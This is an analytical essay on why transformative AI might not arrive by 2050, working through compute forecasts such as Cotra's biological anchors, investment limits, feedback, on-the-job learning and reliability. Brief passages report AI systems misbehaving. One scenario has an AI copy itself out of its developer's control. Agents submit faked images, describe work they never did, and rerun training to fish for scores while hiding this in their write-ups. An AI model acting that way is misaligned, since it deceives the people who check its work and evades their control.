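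A war over AI counts as a catastrophe, whatever its motive, if its damage stops development. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which tells the think tank's five stories year by year, describes a war over AI. China fears that the US will soon have an unbeatable military advantage and proposes that both countries pause military AI. The US refuses because it could not verify the pause, and a month later China invades Taiwan. If a war like this ended in a treaty restricting AI, the treaty would count as the cause only if the industry could have recovered by 2050 without it.

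Slow adoption of capable AI belongs to the hard-AI scenario, as in the imagined world where AI beats every expert but growth stays at 3%. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume better AI leads to more use, and that legal, organisational and cultural barriers might prevent this. Legal barriers are harder to classify. Ordinary liability law that makes hospitals wary of AI fits the hard-AI scenario, because it is one of the difficulties of changing an economy. But laws that governments pass to keep AI out of most jobs are a form of restraint, and they count as regulatory stabilisation if they hold AI below the transformative level.

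In some scenarios, either of two causes would be enough to prevent transformative AI by 2050. If technical difficulty would prevent it anyway, a war that destroys chip factories doesn't change the outcome, so the scenario counts under technical difficulty. Counting it under catastrophe instead would change the share assigned to each cause, but not the total probability that transformative AI fails to arrive.

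The published stories of stalled or interrupted progress sort fairly easily under these rules:

| Story | What slows AI | Cause | Story ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plateau" (Özcan and colleagues) | Shortage of good data, unreliable agents, loss of funding | Hard AI | 2029 |
| "Slow Burn" (Government Office for Science) | Limits on computing power, data and model design | Hard AI | 2030 |
| "Diplomacy" (Özcan and colleagues) | Restrictions after an AI copies itself out of its developer's control | Regulation | 2031–32 |
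| "Arms Race", war ending (Özcan and colleagues) | Invasion of Taiwan | Catastrophe | About 2029 |
| "Open Frontier" (Government Office for Science) | Conflict that disrupts chip supplies | Catastrophe | 2030 |

None of these is a full no-TAI scenario, because they all end about twenty years before 2050. In one ending of "Plateau", AI shares collapse in 2027 but investors start to return in 2028. In "Diplomacy", the US and China restrict the release of powerful models without banning their development, and progress resumes in both endings. Even the war over Taiwan only slows the growth of training compute. "Plateau" also has AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026, but they have sped up instead. A believable version now needs capabilities to stall later and a reason for the stall to last.

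### Why detailed stories feel too likely

The war in "Arms Race" follows a secret American AI programme, a matching Chinese one, the theft of American models, a cyberattack on China's main AI site, the offer of a pause and the American refusal. Including the invasion, the sequence has seven steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, which is a generous estimate, the sequence would have a probability of about 8%.

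This story doesn't feel that unlikely, because each event explains the next. But it must be less likely than the bare statement that China will invade Taiwan before 2050, which is true in this story and in every other story with such an invasion. Many readers would still find the story easier to believe, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise warn that people relying on intuition can underestimate how much a long list of requirements lowers a probability.

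The effect probably differs among the three causes. Wars and pandemics make much more gripping stories than technical difficulty does, so people who judge by vividness may give the hard-AI scenario too little weight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that experts have wrongly called technologies impossible because they could not imagine the route that eventually worked. They suggest that the experts who promised flying cars and moon bases may have made the opposite mistake by failing to imagine everything that could go wrong.

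*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* criticises the assumption that only something dramatic, such as a worldwide police state, could stop AI. It argues for putting more probability on a boring future in which regulation stifles AI while the rest of society carries on as before.

It is safer to estimate the probability of a broad category of scenarios first, then use a detailed story to check that the category contains something that could happen.

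### How the choice of list changes the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list only two successes alongside their twenty failures. In one, people invent and scale up cheap AI and robots. In the other, AI speeds up research and then does much of the research itself. If all 22 futures are equally likely, the chance of success is 2/22, or 9%. They admit that they could equally have listed two failures and twenty successes and argued for 91%.

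They compare the problem to a 20-sided die that is weighted in some unknown way. An estimate of 5% for rolling a 20 seems more sensible than 50%, even though the roll either comes up 20 or doesn't. They think transformative AI is more like one face of the die than like a coin flip.

The analogy is weak because a die has a fixed number of faces, whereas there is no natural way to count futures. The list has separate entries for a third world war, an invasion of Taiwan and an attack on the creators of AI, but these could just as well be one entry for war. Grouping the twenty failures into the three causes, while leaving the two successes alone, raises the calculated chance of success from 9% to 40% without any new information about AI.

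Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that the starting point is subjective but still conclude that a 20% chance of success is "a fairly extreme claim" because there are so many ways to fail. That conclusion relies on the same counting. Their own estimate of 0.4% must be judged separately, because it comes from multiplying ten conditional probabilities.

The choice of list also affects which cause looks more likely. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online collection that has grown to 73 entries, includes 22 futures without artificial general intelligence, so weighting every entry equally would give a 30% chance that it never arrives. People prevent it in ten of the 22, and it is too difficult or impossible in three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list reverses that order, with twelve hard-AI futures and three with deliberate restraint.

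*60+ Possible Futures* does not give its entries equal weight. It leaves readers to assign their own probabilities, and it accepts new suggestions with as little as a 0.01% chance of happening. Equal weights would make sabotage by aliens as likely as a successful AI treaty. The probability of each cause has to come from evidence about that cause, and dividing "war" into three kinds of war should divide its probability among them without making war more likely.

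## Training compute needs far above expectations

The simplest reason TAI might not arrive by 2050 is that it may take far more computing power than anyone can afford by then, even if today's methods could eventually produce it.

Forecasters study this possibility by comparing supply with demand. They estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) TAI requires, project how much developers will have each year, and look for the year in which supply reaches the requirement. Nobody knows the requirement, so they spread probability over a range of values:

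P(TAI affordable by year *t*) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute available in year *t*)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that training TAI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, a 40% chance that it takes 10³⁵ and a 30% chance that it takes 10⁴⁰. If developers will have 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2050, there is a 70% chance that they will have enough to train it by then.

### Cotra's biological anchors

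The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation went into producing human intelligence and used the result as a guide to how much TAI would require. That computation can be counted in several ways, so she used six "anchors", each giving the FLOP a developer would need with 2020 algorithms.

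The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. But AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Cotra therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold.

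The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain, running at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The cost of training it depends on the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, this is about a second. For learning a new profession, it could be months or years. Roughly:

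training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

For the medium-horizon anchor, a typical data point lasts about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, and Cotra's estimates imply about 10¹⁴ data points. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training would take about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The genome anchor also assumes a brain-sized amount of computation and a horizon of years. But its network has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, so training takes far less data.

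| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (days to years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because, if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built TAI already. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

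The last row matters most for the hard-AI scenario. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough to train TAI, and assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive this century. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how to defend 50%. Her main reason for keeping the probability low was that AI already did much better than the comparison with evolution would suggest. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation to train than evolution performed in a single second, yet it was far more capable than the jellyfish-like animals that had the first neurons.

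To project supply, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that computing prices would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Epoch AI summarises the result as an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, which leaves a 53% chance of no TAI by 2050. Raising the last row of the table from 10% to 25%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would have increased that chance to 61%.

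The 53% estimate applies only to the hard-AI scenario. It concerns when developers could afford to train TAI, which may be well before TAI changes the world.

Cotra's forecast depended heavily on its inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative settings gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of 2090, while her aggressive settings gave a 45% chance by 2036.

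In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040 and gave a 60% chance of TAI by 2050, which cut the chance of it not arriving by then to 40%. One reason was that computing power in 2020 had turned out to be nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. Another was that she had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce AI that could do everything else. This second change set an easier milestone, and someone who doubts that AI able to do everything else would soon follow has no reason to adopt it.

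Her timelines kept getting shorter. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative. Her January forecasts had included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research in 2026, and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top human experts.

### What later progress has done to the high anchors

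Cotra's largest error was to underestimate growth in the supply of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with training compute rising 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. She had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy gains. She had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. A later version of the model, which also let AI speed up its own development, gave a median of 2043, or 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

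GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth multiply that by more than a million, so the best models of 2026 have an effective compute of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor, but about two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor, nine below the long-horizon anchor and twelve below the evolution anchor.

The absence of TAI at 10²⁹ FLOP is slight evidence for the high anchors, because making low requirements less probable makes the remaining ones more probable. If it rules out all of the lifetime anchor and a third of the short-horizon anchor, the combined probability of the evolution anchor and the "more than any anchor" row rises from 20% to about 23%.

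The models' abilities are much stronger evidence in the other direction. If the largest training runs now use a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, they use about as much compute as two minutes of evolution by Cotra's count. The resulting models solve open problems in mathematics, so it is hard to believe that the abilities they still lack need as much compute as hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

The long-horizon anchor, which assumes that AI must practise long tasks directly to become good at them, is harder to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day, yet TAI has not arrived. But the length of the tasks a model can do is different from the length of the experience it trains on. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now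 do a day's programming is evidence that skills learned over short periods transfer to long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

Programming may be a special case, though. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that AI improves fastest where feedback is plentiful and a computer can check the answer. AI still struggles with messy work such as running a shop. If learning that kind of work takes months of experience per data point, the compute requirement could still be close to the long-horizon estimate.

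### Ten orders of magnitude by 2050

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, about its recent pace, until the end of 2030 and then doubles every year. It would grow by four orders of magnitude from 2027 to 2030 and by another six (20 × log₁₀ 2) over the next twenty years. Developers in 2050 would then have ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than they do now. A lack of compute would keep TAI from arriving by then only if training it required more than ten billion times what today's best models used.

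On Cotra's scale, this raises the compute supply from 10²⁹ to about 10³⁹ FLOP, beyond the median of every anchor except evolution. Only the last two rows of her table, which have 20% of the weight, are then mostly beyond the available compute. That makes 20% a rough estimate of the probability of no TAI by 2050, since each anchor covers a wide range around its median. Her original model gave 53%, and almost all of the difference comes from faster growth in supply.

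The total changes a great deal with the two growth rates:

| Yearly growth to 2030 | 1.2-fold after 2030 | 1.5-fold | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Tenfold | 5.6 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| Hundredfold | 9.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

*Orders of magnitude of effective compute added from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050.*

The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if progress doubled across the whole field, as METR found it has at Anthropic, and stayed at that pace until 2030, because doubling the orders of magnitude gained each year squares the growth rate. The growth rate after 2030 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it applies for twenty years. Raising it from 1.5-fold to threefold a year adds six orders of magnitude, which is more than four years of growth at the current pace. Each extra year of tenfold growth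 after 2030 adds 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress mostly on language, code and mathematics, so for other work that TAI has to do, supply may be growing more slowly than the table suggests.

### How long computing power can keep growing this fast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its records trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. If that pace has held, the largest training runs of late 2026 use somewhat over 10²⁷ FLOP, and if it continues, those of late 2030 will use several hundred times as much.

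Most of this growth comes from spending. Wiblin estimates that technology companies will invest about $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and that the world's AI computing power is tripling each year. Even so, demand has outgrown supply. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although better chips are now available. Over the previous decade, the cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year.

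One bottleneck is the machines that print the chips, which are among the most complicated devices ever built. The number in operation is growing by only about 20% a year. The rest of the growth in computing power has to come from better chips and from AI taking a larger share of the chips factories can make, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

Electric power is another constraint on training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI thought the largest AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts. The next generation of sites needs more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces. The developer Crusoe aimed to have 1.2 gigawatts running at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and Meta expected its 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030.

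Epoch AI's median projection is that the hardware for the largest training run will cost $200 billion in 2030. Its staff considered higher figures, but the training runs these implied would together have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. They expect shortages of power and chips to slow investment growth after 2030, from about threefold a year to 20% a year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly forecast that compute growth would start slowing around 2029.

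If computing prices go back to falling by 30% a year, the same money will buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. If investment also grows by 20% a year, training compute will grow about 1.7-fold a year after 2030. Investment probably cannot grow much faster, because even 20% a year turns a $200 billion cluster into one costing nearly $8 trillion by 2050, and this scenario assumes that AI has not yet sped up the economy.

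### Longer lead times

Epoch AI also has an argument for why growth would slow before money or electricity ran out. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but the returns are too uncertain. They prefer to expand perhaps tenfold, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to go on. Each of these steps takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that nobody can buy off the shelf:

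- A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately.
- Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year.
- A new data centre, at around $3 billion, takes one to two years.
- At $10 billion to $30 billion, a project may need its own power plant, which takes two to three years.
- At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

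Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale, and these delays accumulate. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

The estimate is uncertain. xAI built the first version of Colossus in 122 days rather than one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay for everything up front. Investors might learn to predict a model's earnings before its release. Epoch AI says lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase, but still expects a slowdown.

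Growth in the world's total AI computing power has not visibly slowed yet. Even if it does, training compute could keep growing at the same rate for a while, because companies could devote a larger share of their hardware to training. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one to two years.

Lead times alone would not delay TAI beyond 2050, since a five-year delay still leaves fifteen years to use a trillion-dollar stock of chips. Lead times matter more for the growth rate after 2030, because they make it unlikely that companies can keep multiplying their spending at close to the present pace.

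### What an investment crash would do

A crash would stop the growth in spending without destroying the chips companies already own. In Epoch AI's conservative projection, which is similar, companies finish the clusters they are building, AI progress disappoints, and investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. Chips would presumably still improve, though perhaps more slowly, since AI companies would fund less of the research.

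If investors pull out at the end of 2027 and effective compute only doubles each year from then on, three years of tenfold growth in the earlier example become three years of doubling. The total added by 2050 falls from 10 orders of magnitude to 7.9. That makes the hard-AI scenario more likely, but the slowdown only changes the outcome if transformative AI requires between 7.9 and 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's models, which is a fairly narrow range.

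A crash would reduce effective compute far more if it permanently lowered the growth rate. If effective compute grew by only 20% a year after 2027, the total growth would be 2.8 orders of magnitude. That would require investors to stay away for a generation and algorithmic progress to nearly stop. One reason to doubt this is that investment in the internet recovered within a few years of the dot-com crash of 2000.

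There is a serious risk of a crash. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built in 2026 must bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, partly because chips wear out. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together on course to reach annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue had been growing so fast that the gap could close within a couple of years, but investors who have paid for such fast growth may leave if it slows to an ordinary rate. But customers still use some AI chips at full capacity six to eight years after their manufacture, which gives owners longer to recover their money.

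### Why TAI might come soon or much later

If the amount of training compute needed for TAI is uncertain, the chance that TAI arrives in a given year depends on how much training compute grows that year. Faster growth reaches more of the possible requirements.

Suppose someone thinks TAI needs between 0 and 15 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's models have, with every value in this made-up range equally likely. As long as effective compute grows tenfold a year, each year covers one order of magnitude. In 2030, after three years without TAI, twelve remain, so the annual hazard (the chance that TAI arrives that year if it has not arrived before) is one in twelve, or about 8%. In 2031 growth slows to a doubling, which covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude out of the remaining eleven, and the hazard drops to under 3%.

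Slower growth in compute also makes the wait much longer. If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2030, half of the remaining range lies within the next 5.5 orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take until the middle of 2036 if compute grows tenfold a year, but 18 years, until 2049, if it only doubles each year. In the slower case, the probability of no TAI by 2050 rises to 45%, from 33% at the start of 2027.

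Cotra's 2022 forecast had the same shape. She gave TAI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so her probability rose by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only one a year in the 2040s. Such a sudden drop makes sense only if one is confident about when growth will slow. Someone who thinks the slowdown could start anytime between 2028 and 2040 should expect the yearly increase to shrink more gradually.

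The argument also depends on TAI needing more compute. If it needs a new idea instead, the chance of finding one each year depends on how many people are looking and how well they can test their guesses, so a slowdown in chip purchases would matter less. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in reply to Cotra's original report. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, if the current approach would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then. So far, progress has come from the current approach, but the objection still applies to any forecast in which the same methods advance slowly for twenty years and nobody replaces them.

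### Could progress continue without more compute?

Algorithmic progress is the strongest argument against a long wait. It accounts for nearly half of the recent growth in effective compute. If training compute stopped growing tomorrow but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow by more than eleven orders of magnitude by 2050. That exceeds the ten in the main example, where growth after 2030 is so slow that algorithms hardly contribute. If training compute grows 1.7-fold a year, algorithms need to improve by only 18% a year for effective compute to double every year.

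Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much for that long. There must be some limit, since no algorithm can learn a difficult skill from almost no computation. Cotra capped the improvement over the century at about four orders of magnitude for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. At threefold a year from 2020, algorithms would reach even the higher cap by about 2030. Either the cap was too low, as her growth rate was, or algorithmic progress is about to become much harder.

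Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing power to mean fewer or smaller experiments. Some improvements only help larger models, so the field would not benefit from them if models stopped getting larger. A funding crash would also cut the number of researchers. Algorithms are therefore unlikely to keep improving at the present rate if compute stops growing.

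AI systems that do research could make up for some of this. In the simple model Cotra used in 2026 to interpret METR's results, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour when labour and experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, a hundred times as much research labour would make progress ten times as fast. AI researchers also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments, but better algorithms let each AI researcher run on less compute. If these savings outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries, progress can keep accelerating on the same hardware.

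Much therefore depends on whether AI can take over research before compute growth slows. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's members gave median forecasts of around the end of 2028 or later for this takeover, but in November they all moved their medians to 2027, when spending should still be rising fast. If the November forecast is right, the doubling assumed after 2030 is far too slow, and only an enormous compute requirement, or an obstacle that compute cannot remove, would delay TAI beyond 2050. Wiblin is more cautious, noting that coding is only one part of AI research and that the messier parts could lag behind it by many years. In that case, the pace of research would still depend on humans in the early 2030s, just as their supply of new chips began to tighten.

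## Obstacles that more computing power does not remove

Some obstacles to AI transforming the world by 2050 would remain even if computing power were free. What AI can do may be limited because it lacks useful feedback on most kinds of work, never learns a job as a new employee does, or stays too unreliable to work unsupervised. Even if AI outperformed every expert, a shortage of robots, experiments that take years and firms that are slow to change would limit its effects on the world.

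To keep TAI from arriving by 2050, an obstacle has to last about 24 years.

### Work that is hard to check

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Each attempt needs a score that is easy to produce and hard to raise by cheating. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score an attempt by checking a proof or running a test. Judging a business plan or a research idea takes an expert's time, and the verdict may come years later and may be wrong.

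AI's results in mathematics show how much it can achieve with good feedback. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

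AI does much worse when it has to judge for itself whether a problem is solved. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

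Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but larger tests have had similar results. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each on research directions suggested by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

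Missing feedback doesn't explain all of this. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which rejected every draft over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers could recognise bad research, but the agents couldn't turn it into good research. AI also fails at some work that a computer can check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

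Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The best evidence against this claim is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video animations, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for the company's newest model in November.

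The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) therefore rose about 27-fold in 13 months. At that rate, the score would pass 90% in the autumn of 2027. Progress may be slower, because the remaining projects are probably harder and some of the gain came from better set-ups. In July, for instance, a second AI played a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision.

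The same index also shows why feedback is a problem. When AI replaced the human reviewers in a trial, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the file and inspecting the 3D model. Training a system on such verdicts would teach it to fool its reviewers.

This obstacle could easily delay transformative AI by several years, but a delay of 24 years seems unlikely. Companies can pay experts to grade work, build simulated workplaces and record which work clients accept. For the problem to last until 2050, all of these methods would have to fail, and skills that AI learned on checkable tasks would have to transfer badly to everything else. AI's rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that these skills transfer fairly well.

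### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful over months by getting to know the firm's customers, software and unwritten rules. An AI model does most of its learning before anyone uses it, and afterwards relies largely on the text it is given and on notes from earlier work. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the reasons AI might arrive late, because it may need continuous learning that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

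Some evidence suggests that current models have this problem. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study drifted over six days from explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. But neither study separates poor learning from poor judgement.

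The usual reply is that AI will learn to do more with less data. The AI Futures Project made this argument in 2025 against *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. The project attributes the difference to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each experience, and sees no reason why AI should stay below the human level. People already differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude.

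Humans prove that learning this efficiently is possible, but not that anyone will soon find out how to build a system that does it. If that requires a new idea, no one can predict from trends when it will come. This limit on ability is therefore the one that could most plausibly last for decades.

Still, an AI that learned as efficiently as people by the late 2030s could overcome this obstacle before 2050. A person might master a profession in ten years of study and practice. An AI that started in 2038 and learned at the same rate would finish in 2048, and thousands of copies could learn in parallel and pool their experience. The obstacle would last until 2050 only if AI learned much less efficiently than people until about 2040 and heavy training in advance were a poor substitute for efficient learning.

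### Reliability

An AI that usually succeeds may still be useless for work in which a single mistake can do serious damage. The chance of failure also grows with the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to 85.8%.

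The test makes AI look less reliable than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working with pen and paper also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group.

The errors also cluster on particular questions. If each of the sixteen answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time, and the actual figure is much higher. Clustering helps developers look for weak spots and fix them, but it also means that asking the same model again often won't catch the mistake.

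Misleading reports are a worse problem than ordinary errors. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. One described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. If a person has to check everything an AI reports, automation saves much less work.

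Unreliability is still unlikely to hold AI back until 2050, because even slow improvement could be enough. If error rates halved only once every three years, they would fall 256-fold over those 24 years, turning a 3% error rate into about 0.01%. Unreliability would remain an obstacle only if there were some kinds of error that training could not remove and a second AI could not catch. In the meantime, unreliability delays unsupervised use of AI more than it delays progress in what AI can do, especially in medicine, transport and other work where mistakes do serious harm.

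### Would automating AI research remove these limits?

If AI takes over AI research in the next few years, it could work on its own shortcomings. People disagree about how quickly an AI that can replace a company's human researchers would lead to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project expects a short gap between SAR and TED-AI. Its model forecasts everything from the automation of coding to superintelligence within one framework, in which TED-AI is a further milestone of AI research. The basic reasoning, as Mowshowitz gives it, is that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, so TED-AI follows quickly.

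The project's latest forecast, in which Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, depends heavily on this assumption. For example, someone who put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 70% and the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year at 50% would have to think that, if the SAR arrives, there is a 71% chance that TED-AI follows by the end of the year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this assumes away the main disagreement. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that it will then run short of things it can't get inside an AI company, such as data on how other kinds of work succeed or fail. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is about AI research and does not show whether the next step is easy. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he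 has not thought about it enough to argue for it.

He also doubts that AI research is as close to automation as METR's figures suggest. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By his calculation, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

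These are good reasons to doubt a date of 2027, but weak reasons to doubt one of 2050. If a SAR arrived in 2032, there would still be 18 years to reach TED-AI. During that time, the SAR could design systems that learn from less data, while companies used those systems in ordinary jobs and collected the experience the systems lacked. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that a similar step takes less than four years and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. That step is from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields.

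The AI Futures Project's assumption of months is therefore too confident, but the objection to it supports a delay of years rather than decades. A longer delay would require a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that is very good at improving AI on measurable tasks but almost useless at improving it at anything else.

### Robots and physical work

TED-AI doesn't need a body, so a lack of good robots would not stop it from arriving, but it might stop the economy from transforming. If AI did half of all work for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half, output would double, provided the economy still needed both kinds of work in the same proportions. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. That would be a historic boom, but far short of the tenfold acceleration that usually marks TAI.

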